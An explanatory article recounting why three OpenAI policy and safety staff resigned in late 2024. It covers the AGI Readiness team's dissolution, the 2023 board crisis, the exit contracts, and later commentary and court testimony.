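# Why Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell Left OpenAI in Late 2024

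## OpenAI's AGI Readiness team and the departures of late 2024

Miles Brundage, Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell worked on AI policy and safety at OpenAI and resigned in late 2024. Each wrote a note to colleagues explaining the resignation, then made it public. Brundage also published a long essay. The three had worked together on whether OpenAI and the world would be ready for the artificial general intelligence (AGI) the company was trying to build. OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team, which was responsible for that question, as Brundage left.

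By AGI, OpenAI means a highly autonomous system that can do most economically valuable work better than people can, according to the definition quoted in Obsolete's *End of an Era*. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

### The team and its work

Brundage had been at OpenAI for over six years. Before that, he earned a doctorate in the human and social dimensions of science and technology at Arizona State University, was a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford and worked at the US Department of Energy. His first job at OpenAI was as a research scientist working on policy. He later led the company's policy research, and his final title was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness.

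In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), the essay that accompanied his resignation, Brundage credited the teams he had led with starting the company's external red teaming programme, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave before its public release. He also credited them with leading work on the company's first several system cards, the documents published alongside a model that describe its abilities, the risks the developer found and what the developer did about them. The teams also published papers on the social effects of language models and AI agents, the regulation of frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and compute governance (policy that works through the chips AI runs on). Brundage's view that this work was important is his own judgment, but the papers and system cards are public.

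Ngo was a governance researcher who reported to Brundage, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*. He had worked on AI safety since 2018 and joined OpenAI from Google DeepMind in 2021. He co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, a paper on how AI systems trained by current methods could come to pursue goals their makers did not intend.

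Campbell also joined in 2021, to help set up safety policies and processes for the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their products. She then moved to Policy Research, where she worked closely with Brundage. Her work there included tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents and the possibility of digital sentience.

As Senior Advisor, Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board. He used "AGI readiness" as shorthand for being ready to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely, securely and beneficially. He deliberately avoided defining a single threshold because he thought the term AGI suggested an on-off switch, and his team was working on a framework of levels instead. He distinguished OpenAI's readiness to look after increasingly powerful systems from the world's readiness to manage what such systems can do. Because the world's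 readiness includes regulating OpenAI and its competitors, the team's job included thinking about how outsiders should constrain the company that employed it.

Campbell described the work in similar terms in May 2026, when she testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, Piedmont Exedra reported from the courtroom, and worried especially about a few companies controlling a disproportionate share of AI capability. (Musk, a co-founder, argued that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable mission. A jury rejected the suit later that month, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.)

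Accounts differ on whether Brundage's role was growing. He thanked his managers for trusting him with increasing responsibility. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, wrote that his job had narrowed from safety testing methods and current AI governance questions to AGI alone. Over the same years, OpenAI had hired senior policy staff with backgrounds in government and politics, including Anna Makanju and Chris Lehane, and Meyer wrote that they had taken over some of Brundage's nearer-term policy research. Both accounts may be right, since he could have gained a more senior title while handling a smaller share of the company's policy work.

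### October to December 2024

On Wednesday 23 October 2024, Brundage announced that he was resigning and that the AGI Readiness team was being disbanded. His last day was that Friday. The Economic Research group under Pamela Mishkin, until recently part of the team, moved to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. The remaining members were to join other teams. Brundage was arranging to hand some projects to Joshua Achiam, who was building a new Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in early 2026.

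OpenAI gave no reason for closing the team, as heise online's *Artificial General Intelligence* noted at the time. NBC DFW's *OpenAI disbands another safety team, as head advisor for ‘AGI Readiness' resigns* reports that a spokesperson told CNBC the company fully supported Brundage's decision to do policy research outside industry. The statement is about Brundage, not his team, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have closed the team had he stayed.

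Lilian Weng, the vice president of research and safety, announced her resignation in early November. Ngo announced his the following week. By then, Transformer had counted eight safety-focused employees, besides the better-known names, who had left that year. Campbell followed around the end of November, after almost three and a half years at the company.

Campbell testified in 2026 that OpenAI had given members of the team the chance to find other jobs inside the company. About half of them left instead, she said, according to Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*. The number of people who left is unclear.

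OpenAI was changing quickly when Brundage, Ngo and Campbell left. It grew from 770 employees in November 2023 to about 1,700 a year later, according to Obsolete. Chief technology officer Mira Murati, research chief Bob McGrew and research vice president Barret Zoph announced their departures on the same day in September 2024. In early October the company raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and its board was considering restructuring it into a for-profit business.

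Ngo and Campbell were writing to colleagues who had lived through the events of the past year, and both referred to those events in their notes without describing them. Outside readers need some account of the board crisis of November 2023, the end of the Superalignment team and the dispute over exit contracts.

### The board crisis of November 2023

In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm, with a cap on investors' returns, to pay for its increasingly expensive research. The nonprofit's board kept control so that the mission would come before profit. On 17 November 2023 that board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive.

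The journalist Karen Hao reconstructed Altman's firing in a book based on more than 300 interviews, and *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (中国企业家杂志, 2026) retells her account. Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to go to a Formula 1 race, when he joined a video call. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, told him that he was fired and that the announcement was about to go out. The board said publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it, a phrase that Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting...*.

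More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Murati signed first, Brundage was among the earliest to follow, and even Sutskever signed. Campbell signed too, but she told the court in 2026 that she did so because she feared OpenAI would otherwise fall apart and its staff would end up at Microsoft, its biggest corporate backer. She expected Microsoft to care even less about safety. The board agreed to take Altman back four days after firing him, and most of the directors who had removed him later left the board.

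The 2026 trial brought out more about their reasons. Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified that Altman had resisted oversight and lied, and that senior leaders had brought their own concerns to the board. Murati testified that Altman had once falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board. Musk's side had an interest in such evidence, but both women gave it under oath, and Murati had been Altman's chief technology officer.

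The new board itself worried people working on safety. Campbell testified that she was concerned the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit in April 2024, said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that the removal of the safety-focused directors "sealed the deal" for him. The crisis had also shown that the board had the formal power to dismiss the chief executive but could not enforce the dismissal when the staff opposed it.

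### The end of the Superalignment team

In 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and fellow researcher Jan Leike. The team did technical research on how to steer and control AI systems much smarter than humans, while AGI Readiness worked on policy. OpenAI said it would commit 20% of its computing power to Superalignment over four years.

Sutskever and Leike resigned within days of each other in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI then dissolved their team and folded its work into wider research. Sutskever wrote on leaving that he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike was much harsher, writing in posts on 17 May that he had long disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities, that his team had sometimes struggled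 to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune later reported that the team never got its 20%, which fits his complaint about computing power. Altman replied that he was sad to see Leike leave and that OpenAI had more to do.

According to Piedmont Exedra's summary of Campbell's testimony, the Superalignment team closed at the end of 2024, along with her own team. Reports from the time show that Superalignment closed in May that year.

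More people left over the summer. In August Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Goldman that by his count about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. He acknowledged that some of the Superalignment staff had moved to other teams where they could do similar work. A spokesperson answered that OpenAI was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems". In July the company had also moved Aleksander Madry to a job focused on AI reasoning. He had headed its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks from frontier models. In October OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, the second team devoted to the long-term risks of AI that it had shut in less than six months.

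### The exit contracts

On the day of Leike's posts, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit papers included a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. The agreement lasted for life, and even acknowledging that it existed violated it, according to Piper's report as quoted in Willison (2024). Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper wrote that this was likely worth millions of dollars. Obsolete dates the practice to 2019 at the latest. It came to light because Kokotajlo refused to sign and then talked to Piper.

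Altman apologised on 18 May in a post reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024). He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in the documents, and that he had not known about it but should have. Vox then published leaked documents that made it harder to believe he had not known. One, dated 10 April 2023, showed that Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the holding company for OpenAI's equity. Business Insider reported that these gave the holding company sweeping powers over that equity, and Gizmodo reported that other executives had signed the exit paperwork. Altman's signature does not prove that he knew about the provision, since he may have signed without reading the documents in full. The main objection still stands although OpenAI never carried out the threat, because people who feared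 losing their equity had reason to keep quiet.

The company reversed the policy within a week of the first report. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that Altman and two other executives took questions from staff on 22 May. The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement language from its exit paperwork and released former staff from the promise "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). The exception covers contracts in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Piper later wrote that she had been in touch with around half a dozen former employees, and that all of them said they had been released.

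For anyone leaving in October or November 2024, the standard contract no longer forbade criticism, and OpenAI had said in writing that it would not take back equity over it. The reversal did not change confidentiality obligations, and nondisclosure terms are normal at technology companies. In a June 2024 open letter about the lack of protection for whistleblowers, current and former employees wrote that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about the abilities and risks of their systems. A person leaving that autumn could say publicly that OpenAI had its priorities wrong, but could not as safely publish the internal facts that would show it. Anyone who kept equity also still had a financial stake in the company's success. The mild tone of the late-2024 notes is therefore poor evidence that the people leaving were forbidden to criticize OpenAI, though it does not show that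 they told everything they knew.

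## Brundage's reasons for working outside the industry

In an essay published while he was still an OpenAI employee, Brundage called the position he was giving up "essentially my dream job" and gave three reasons for wanting to influence AI from outside the industry. He lacked the time and the freedom to publish on all the topics he cared about, he wanted to be less biased, and he had done much of what he set out to do at the company. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most, but said each had played some part.

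### Time and freedom to publish

Brundage had no time at OpenAI for several research topics he thought important, and he expected some of that research to have more effect if it came from outside a company. He also found it increasingly hard to publish on everything he wanted to, because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its researchers' work from so many angles before publication.

Brundage thought some limits on publishing were reasonable in industry, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy. But he had not always agreed with the company's position, and he wrote that "for me the constraints have become too much". Companies want to protect trade secrets, and they know that readers may mistake an employee's paper for their official position. Limits on publishing probably hinder a policy researcher more than most staff, because policy research is often about the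 company itself, its competitors or the laws that should bind them.

The essay gives no example of a paper that OpenAI blocked, delayed or changed. Brundage listed six topics for his future work: measuring and forecasting AI progress, regulating the safety and security of frontier AI, AI's economic effects, speeding up its beneficial uses, compute governance, and "AI grand strategy", the overall plan for making AI benefit everyone. He had already published on all six before and during his time at OpenAI, but he expected leaving to change the angle he could take and how fast he could share his findings.

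One passage on compute governance shows why publishing quickly might matter. People inside frontier labs had increasingly seen that models perform better when they use more computing power to answer a question, as well as when developers use more to train them. Brundage wrote that public analysis of what this meant for policy had only recently begun in earnest. He did not blame publication review for the delay, but a well-informed researcher who could publish without waiting for approval could help to close such a gap.

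Brundage's views on China are the clearest example of a difference in perspective. He argued in a personal essay that if democratic countries treat AI as a race against autocratic ones, companies are more likely to cut corners on safety, and the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which is central to the supply of AI chips, increases. He wanted countries to cooperate instead. Obsolete called this perhaps the most significant part of the essay and named Altman among the powerful people pushing for a race. Brundage published the essay while still an employee, so OpenAI did not make it impossible to disagree publicly with its chief executive. But publishing a personal essay in his last week is not the same as building a research programme on the argument.

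Some outside readers thought OpenAI had treated Brundage badly. Obsolete concluded that the company was policing his publications too harshly and, like Meyer, brought up Helen Toner, a director at the time of the November 2023 board crisis. Altman had reportedly tried to remove her from the board over an academic paper he considered too critical of OpenAI's approach to safety. This suggests that Altman cared a good deal about published criticism, but it is weaker evidence about the review of employees' papers, since Toner was a director, not an employee.

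### Actual and perceived independence

Brundage described two separate problems with bias. He found it hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day, and he was sure he had shown some bias despite his efforts. His job also affected how people took his statements, however good his analysis was. He thought people were right to question policy ideas from industry because the companies have money at stake.

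Actual independence is freedom from an organisation's influence, and perceived independence is other people's belief in that freedom. A careful employee may reach sound conclusions that nobody outside trusts, and people may wrongly trust an outsider whose funding is secret. Resigning does more for perceived independence, at least at first, because Brundage's departure from OpenAI is public, but the friendships and habits of thought he formed over six years do not end as soon as he leaves. The essay does not mention whether he kept any OpenAI equity, which would affect both kinds of independence.

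Brundage did not expect to persuade everyone. He expected some people to think him too sympathetic to industry because he had worked in it, and others to dismiss him for his connections to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has historical ties to AI safety. He had criticised the movement and did not consider himself a member. He hoped only to make it obvious to anyone paying close attention that such labels were unfair.

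Brundage hoped his warnings would be more credible from outside the industry. He thought that AI capabilities were improving very quickly and that policymakers needed to act sooner, but he wrote that people often dismiss such claims as hype when they come from industry. If powerful AI is close, OpenAI's products are worth more and investors have more reason to put money into them. Listeners who expect the company's staff to exaggerate progress therefore learn little from even a sincere employee's claim, and the same claim is better evidence when it comes from someone with nothing to sell.

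A few years before leaving OpenAI, Brundage had argued to effective altruists that forecasting when particular capabilities would arrive was not necessarily the best use of their time, since many good policies make sense whatever the date. By 2024 he had changed his mind because he now thought that most policymakers do not act until a situation feels urgent, and he cited the many warnings about pandemics before COVID. He planned to make the case for urgency with measurements of what AI models can do, projections from those measurements, and analysis of what particular policies would achieve. In some areas he thought the ideas already existed and only political will was missing, so he planned to do advocacy as well as research. For example, he wanted Congress to properly fund the US AI Safety Institute and the bureau that oversees exports of advanced chips.

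By leaving, Brundage lost access to some information about the most advanced systems. He considered this loss acceptable because enough was public to justify a sense of urgency, and because he saw no large gap between what the labs had and what anyone could use. Given how small he thought the gap was, he did not know exactly why people in industry seemed to find it easier to feel that AGI was coming. If secret information does not explain their conviction, some of it may come from working among people who share it, which would give outsiders a reason to discount it. Some may also come from using the systems all day, which outsiders could do too.

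How much the lost access matters depends on the work. Public test results may be enough to argue that AI is improving fast, but they cannot show whether a company follows its own safety procedures. In January 2026 Brundage launched AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes third-party audits of AI companies. *The Launch of AVERI* defines such audits as resting on "deep, secure access to non-public information". He was now trying to get outside auditors some of the access he had given up. This is consistent with his 2024 essay, where he called public information sufficient only for the case for urgency and was already asking how companies could prove their systems safe without giving away valuable secrets.

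### OpenAI's offer of support

OpenAI offered Brundage funding, API credits (free use of its models) and early access to new models for whatever he did next, and assured him that it would not ask to review publications in return. Brundage appreciated the offer but had not made a final decision, because accepting "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence". He intended to decide with his future collaborators, weighing any loss of independence against the research that the support would make possible.

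OpenAI's promise not to review Brundage's work addressed his complaint about publishing but only part of the worry about independence. A researcher who relies on a company's grant may soften a criticism without being asked, for fear of losing the next grant. Foundations can also provide money, but only OpenAI can provide early access to its models, so a researcher would lose more by refusing that part of the offer.

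AVERI's published list of funders does not include OpenAI or any other AI developer. Brundage named several foundations, companies and individuals as its sources of funding, and wrote that no single donor provided a majority. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough to pay 14 staff and run for two years.

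By the time AVERI launched, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines Lab had all offered it API credits. Later that month, TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, reported that AVERI had received credits from six frontier developers for testing but avoided taking their cash. The summary does not name the six, though OpenAI is very likely one of them. Credits from several competitors leave AVERI less dependent on any one company, and credits cannot pay salaries. Brundage's launch announcement does not mention early model access, so it is unclear what came of that part of OpenAI's offer. It is also unclear whether he took any support from OpenAI between his resignation and AVERI's founding in 2025.

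AVERI avoided taking the labs' money but still had conflicts of interest. Current and former employees of frontier AI companies donated to it, though no executives did. Brundage described these donors to Kahn as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, but some of them may also own shares in the companies AVERI wants audited. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, is an insurer that writes safety standards and wants auditors to check that companies meet them, so it has reason to want both accurate audits and more of them. On the podcast *Scaling Laws* in April 2026, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed how AVERI handles the tension between being close to the industry and staying independent of it.

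### Advice already given

Brundage's third reason rests on his distinction between OpenAI's readiness for more capable AI and the world's. He had already told OpenAI's executives and board "a fair amount" about what the company needed to do and where the gaps were, and he thought he could do more for the world's readiness from outside.

"Neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", Brundage wrote, and the world was not ready either. He added that OpenAI's leaders would not find this controversial, and that 
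it was a separate question whether OpenAI and the world were on track to be ready when it matters. He thought this would depend on how the culture of safety and security developed, how regulation changed companies' incentives, and how hard it proved to make AI safe. He gave no forecast, but considered the remaining gaps large enough to keep him in AI policy for the rest of his career.

Brundage saw recent additions to OpenAI's board as steps in the right direction. Campbell was more worried about the new directors, but the two may have been thinking of different appointments, because the board had changed more than once since the crisis.

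Some readers suspected a less friendly reason why Brundage had finished giving advice. Obsolete quoted a Twitter user, @renormalized, who doubted that he would have nothing new to say about AI policy in future. If he was done telling executives what to do, the user wrote, "the natural conclusion is that he saw they weren't listening". Brundage did not write this, but some circumstantial evidence supports it. OpenAI had recently opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, while Brundage was arguing that regulation was necessary. However, he did not write that he had advised the company to support the bill, or how executives had responded to any of his advice. He had also claimed only to have told them a fair amount, so he could have had more to say and still judged that another year of advising them would achieve less than a year of public work.

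In the essay, Brundage also argued that companies will not necessarily give safety the attention it deserves, partly because what is good for a company can differ from what is good for society. Competition makes this worse. A lab that would spend three more months on testing if its rivals did the same may cut corners instead, because it cannot check whether they will and expects them to cut corners or change their minds later. Brundage acknowledged that commercial incentives encourage some safety work, but he thought it irresponsible to rely on them for risks that are new, ambiguous, spread across many people, or unlikely but catastrophic. Persuading every executive at one lab would not solve the problem of competition, because it also depends on what the other labs do. Regulation and external verification could solve it, and both are easier to campaign for from outside the industry.

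Brundage noted that this was not a comment about OpenAI in particular. Obsolete pointed out that he also did not write that OpenAI was better than its competitors.

### Who should work at OpenAI

Brundage did not advise others to follow him. He thought working at OpenAI was one of the most impactful things most people could hope to do, and that in many or most cases someone with the chance should take it. He considered work there on safety, security and spreading the benefits of AI particularly valuable. He also encouraged people who build the models and products to join, provided they used their influence to make the work safer. Regulation settled few of the important decisions about frontier AI, so the people at the company made them, and its culture therefore mattered more than it would elsewhere.

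Brundage thought people could do some kinds of policy research better outside the industry, and he expected this to be true of policy research more often than of safety and security work. Someone who makes a model harder to misuse needs access to the model and the authority to change it, and the change works whether or not the public trusts that person. A policy researcher mostly produces arguments, which are less useful if nobody believes their author is impartial. But Brundage also wanted some people inside OpenAI to push for good policy positions, and he valued independent safety research.

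Brundage's parting message to colleagues, which Obsolete reproduced in full, is more urgent in tone than his essay. He told them that OpenAI needed employees committed to rigorous decisions about releasing its models and using them internally, which he expected to become more important over time. He said there was limited time to improve the company's culture and processes. Some colleagues had told him they were sad to lose someone so willing to raise concerns. He thought this assumed that speaking up has bad consequences for those who do it and that only certain people can do it, and he disagreed. He wrote that people almost always overestimate those consequences, and that OpenAI "won't make the right decisions if we succumb to groupthink". He described an obligation to speak up even when it was hard, while staying kind and respectful.

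This advice was easier for Brundage to give than for some of his readers to follow. He had been at the company for six years, and his job was to give frank advice. A new engineer could reasonably expect to face worse consequences for the same candour, especially a few months after staff learned that OpenAI's exit contracts had threatened people's equity. His colleagues' concern about losing him was also reasonable. He acknowledged that he was giving up some opportunities for influence, and hoped to make up for it by having more effect on the wider field.

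Brundage encouraged others to join OpenAI, which may also help explain why he criticised it so gently. Obsolete described a dilemma for safety researchers who feel that the company neglects safety. Complaining publicly puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but it also discourages other safety-minded people from applying. That matters little if the leadership will never change, but if it might, the company loses the people who could change it. Obsolete took Brundage's remarks about culture as indirect evidence that he had weighed this, but accepted that he might simply have had few complaints. In March 2025 he accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of its 2019 model GPT-2, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. This does not show whether he was holding back in 2024, because OpenAI may have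 given him new reasons to object since then.

### OpenAI's response and other readings

Coinlive's *Yet Another OpenAI Executive Departs* reports that Altman supported the resignation and suggested that Brundage's policy work outside OpenAI would benefit the company, though the article paraphrases Altman without quoting him. An OpenAI spokesperson told Meyer that independent research would let Brundage have an impact on a wider scale, and that the company was excited to learn from it.

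Altman also saw the essay before it was published. Brundage thanked about thirty people for their input on earlier drafts, including Altman, Mishkin and other OpenAI staff, and outsiders such as the economist Tyler Cowen. He said the views were his own, but did not describe what anyone had suggested or whether he had changed anything as a result. Although he was leaving partly to escape review, he showed his reasons to the head of the company while he still worked there. That is a reason not to read much into the absence of harsher criticism. It also makes the criticism he did publish more credible, since he kept it in after his employer had a chance to object.

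Obsolete suspected that the timing was related to OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit business, which Brundage's essay does not mention. When the company created its for-profit arm in 2019, Brundage wrote that he was concerned at first, because its nonprofit status was part of what had attracted him. He was reassured by the steps OpenAI had taken to protect its mission and by how many colleagues had raised the same concern. By late 2024 many of those colleagues had left. Obsolete checked four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there, though it noted that five years is a very long time at a startup.

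Meyer suggested that Brundage, whose job had already been narrowed, may finally have decided to leave because he lost the economics group to Chatterji. Meyer acknowledged that Brundage did not give this reason in his essay. Brundage mentioned the economists' move there only to explain what would happen to his team. He had not replied to a request for comment when Meyer's article appeared.

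## Why Richard Ngo and Rosie Campbell said they left

Ngo announced his resignation on 13 November 2024, three weeks after Brundage, in a Slack message to colleagues that he also posted on Twitter/X. "There was no single main driver of my decision", he wrote, as quoted by Data Center Dynamics, but he described two concerns. He had many unanswered questions about the events of the previous twelve months, which made it harder for him to trust that his work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. He had also come to think that helping with OpenAI's mission of making AGI go well was much harder than it once seemed.

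### What Ngo found hard about the mission

Ngo thought the "making AGI" part of the mission was well on track. He and others had gradually realised how hard it is to contribute "in a robustly positive way" to the "go well" part, especially to preventing threats to humanity's survival. He did not define "robustly positive", but he presumably meant that a contribution would help in most of the ways the future might go, not only if the person making it had guessed right about AI.

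More than a year later, Ngo gave an example of how safety work can backfire, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast, Manifold. People worried about AI often talk to policymakers about bioweapons, because that risk is easy to understand. Someone trying to stop terrorists from building bioweapons may want to concentrate power, but concentrated power is easier for an AI system to seize. He also said that each new AI lab took AGI more seriously than the one before and claimed to care more about safety, and in many measurable ways it did. But taking AGI seriously also made each lab better at building it. If he is right, a researcher who joins the most safety-minded company may help speed up the technology they are worried about.

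In the note, Ngo added that the scale of what AGI might do "can easily amplify people's biases, rationalizations, and tribalism". Transformer reported that he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI despite the ups and downs. He asked his colleagues to be clear about "when and how decisions actually serve the mission". He was not immediately looking for another job and planned to do mostly independent research on AI governance and alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

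Ngo did not name the events that troubled him. Twelve months before his note, OpenAI's board was about to fire Altman, so the intervening year included the board crisis, the end of the Superalignment team and the dispute over exit contracts. His later remarks suggest that the contracts mattered to him. He told Hsu that staff had argued about them at the time. Some thought such terms were reasonably normal for a hedge fund, and others replied that OpenAI was not trying to be a hedge fund and held itself to much higher standards. Ngo had struggled with what standards to apply to the head of an AI company. He thought that people who see themselves as trying to gain an extremely large amount of power should meet correspondingly high standards, and suggested comparing them to wartime generals and political leaders.

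### Distrust of OpenAI's leadership

Ngo was more direct in January 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers. Other users were debating whether he and Brundage had resigned over safety policies. Ngo replied that "OpenAI leadership being untrustworthy" had been a significant factor in his decision and that bad safety policies had not.

Ngo was sympathetic to companies that did not know which safety policies to adopt. He thought many of the policies that he and other safety advocates had pushed for were mostly "kayfabe", a professional wrestling term for a staged performance that everyone treats as real. A company can use such a policy to show that it is willing to make sacrifices for safety without making anything much safer. He did really want OpenAI to take a few measures, most clearly to improve its security. But he wrote that if security had been his reason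 for leaving, he would have tried harder to find out what protections the company already had and objected to specific problems internally before he resigned.

For an employee deciding whether to stay, it matters a great deal whether the problem is bad policies or untrustworthy leaders. If the leaders listen and keep their word, the employee has a good reason to stay and argue for better policies. Winning the argument is worth less if the leaders might abandon the new policy when it becomes expensive, or mislead staff about whether they are following it. An employee who stays under such leaders may also be giving the company a reputation for safety that it does not deserve.

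Ngo did not spell out this argument, but his job would have left him particularly exposed to the problem. He told Hsu that Altman had recruited him with a Facebook message to be OpenAI's in-house futurist, and that the two met fairly regularly. Ngo doubted that the role would have existed without Altman's interest in it. He had far more access to the chief executive than most employees did, but much of his influence depended on that one person.

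Ngo acknowledged that the line between leadership and policy is blurry. He thought it reasonable to count a rule against non-disparagement agreements as a safety policy, although he would call it a question of how a lab governs itself. His resignation note was milder than his LessWrong comment. In the note he doubted that his work would do good, a doubt he could have had even at a company with honest leaders. People tend to be polite in farewell messages, so the comment is probably the better guide to what he thought of OpenAI's leadership, though two more months of reflection may have hardened his view.

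Ngo was more generous about Altman on Manifold, describing him as having "a very earnest mode" and "a Machiavellian mode". He thought Altman was so good at both that people were sometimes shocked when he switched. Ngo said he was relying on public events and not hinting at anything secret. Hsu, whose startup Altman had once invested in, objected that even a leader with entirely altruistic goals sometimes has to be Machiavellian. Ngo thought this was "somewhat true".

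Since leaving, Ngo has worked independently on agent foundations, the theoretical study of what intelligence is. He is interested in the idea that every intelligent mind is in some sense made of several agents, and he uses ideas from sociology and political theory to study how such agents stay unified. He hopes this work will also help with AI governance. In December 2025 he published *The Gentle Romance*, a collection of 22 science fiction stories about AI and humanity.

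### Campbell's note

Campbell told colleagues that she had always been driven by the mission of ensuring safe and beneficial AGI. After Brundage left and OpenAI dissolved the AGI Readiness team, she believed she could pursue that mission more effectively outside the company. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* describes her as a former leader of OpenAI's Policy Frontiers team. She was glad that OpenAI had supported "neglected, slightly weird" policy research, the sort that becomes important if one takes the possibility of transformative AI seriously. She wrote that it broke her heart a little that she couldn't see a place for herself to "continue doing this kind of work".

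She also had broader worries. Some of the changes over the past year or so had unsettled her, as had the loss of many people who shaped OpenAI's culture. Like Ngo, she did not identify the changes. She ended with four pieces of advice for the people who remained:

- Remember that the mission is not simply to build AGI, because there is still much to do to ensure that it benefits humanity.
- Take seriously the prospect that OpenAI's current approach to safety may not be enough for the vastly more powerful systems it expects this decade.
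- Try to say true things even when they are inconvenient or hard to face.
- Act with appropriate gravitas, since this is not just another tech product.

Campbell's advice about safety comes closest to a criticism of OpenAI's technical work, but it concerns future systems, and she did not write that the company's existing products were unsafe. Futurism reported that she had left "amid concerns about its safety practices", which makes her objection sound more like a complaint about what OpenAI was already doing. Her advice does suggest that she thought some colleagues needed the reminder, and her request to say inconvenient truths resembles Brundage's warning about groupthink.

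Campbell planned to take a break before committing to another job. She wanted to find the gaps in AI safety and policy. The questions that interested her included how much testing AI models can contribute to safety and what to do about possible AI sentience. She later joined Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies the welfare of AI systems.

### Campbell's testimony in 2026

Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness in May 2026, and she explained some of what she had left vague. When she joined, she said, OpenAI was "very research-focused" and people often talked about AGI and safety. It gradually became more like a product company, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. This may be one of the changes she had in mind in 2024, although her note does not mention products.

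Campbell's account of her resignation hardly changed. Of the other jobs on offer at OpenAI, she saw none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, Piedmont Exedra reported. She told the court that the company would struggle to achieve its mission if nobody did that work. Business Insider's heading, which has her saying that she "quit over safety", is fair if it refers to the closure of a safety team, but misleading if readers take it to mean that she resigned over a dangerous product.

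Campbell described one failure of safety procedure. Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed models before release, had evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she thought OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", so that people could rely on the company to follow its own procedures. According to TechCrunch, the incident was one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board of directors to fire Altman in 2023. Business Insider's report seems to combine it with a separate dispute over whether a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review.

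For someone who works on governance, a low-risk release is a useful example of a safety problem because it shows whether a company follows its rules when following them is inconvenient and little seems to be at stake. It also shows how a business partner can weaken a safety process that OpenAI's own staff designed. But Campbell did not mention the incident in her note, and nothing in the reports of her testimony suggests that it made her resign.

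OpenAI's lawyers got two concessions from Campbell on cross-examination. Reporters gave different accounts of one, which was about money. TechCrunch reported that she acknowledged that building AGI probably required significant funding, but added that building a superintelligent model without the right safety measures would not fit the mission of the organisation she had joined. Piedmont Exedra reported that she accepted that OpenAI needed computing power to develop commercial products, but said that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". The accounts are compatible if she was separating the goal of building AGI from that of making it benefit humanity, as she had in her advice to colleagues. If OpenAI's mission requires it to build AGI first, commercial growth is much easier to defend, because building AGI is expensive.

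Campbell also conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company, though she called this her "speculative opinion". The comparison was awkward for Musk, but it is weak evidence that OpenAI's approach was good enough, since a company can be safer than a rival and still not be safe enough for the technology it is building.

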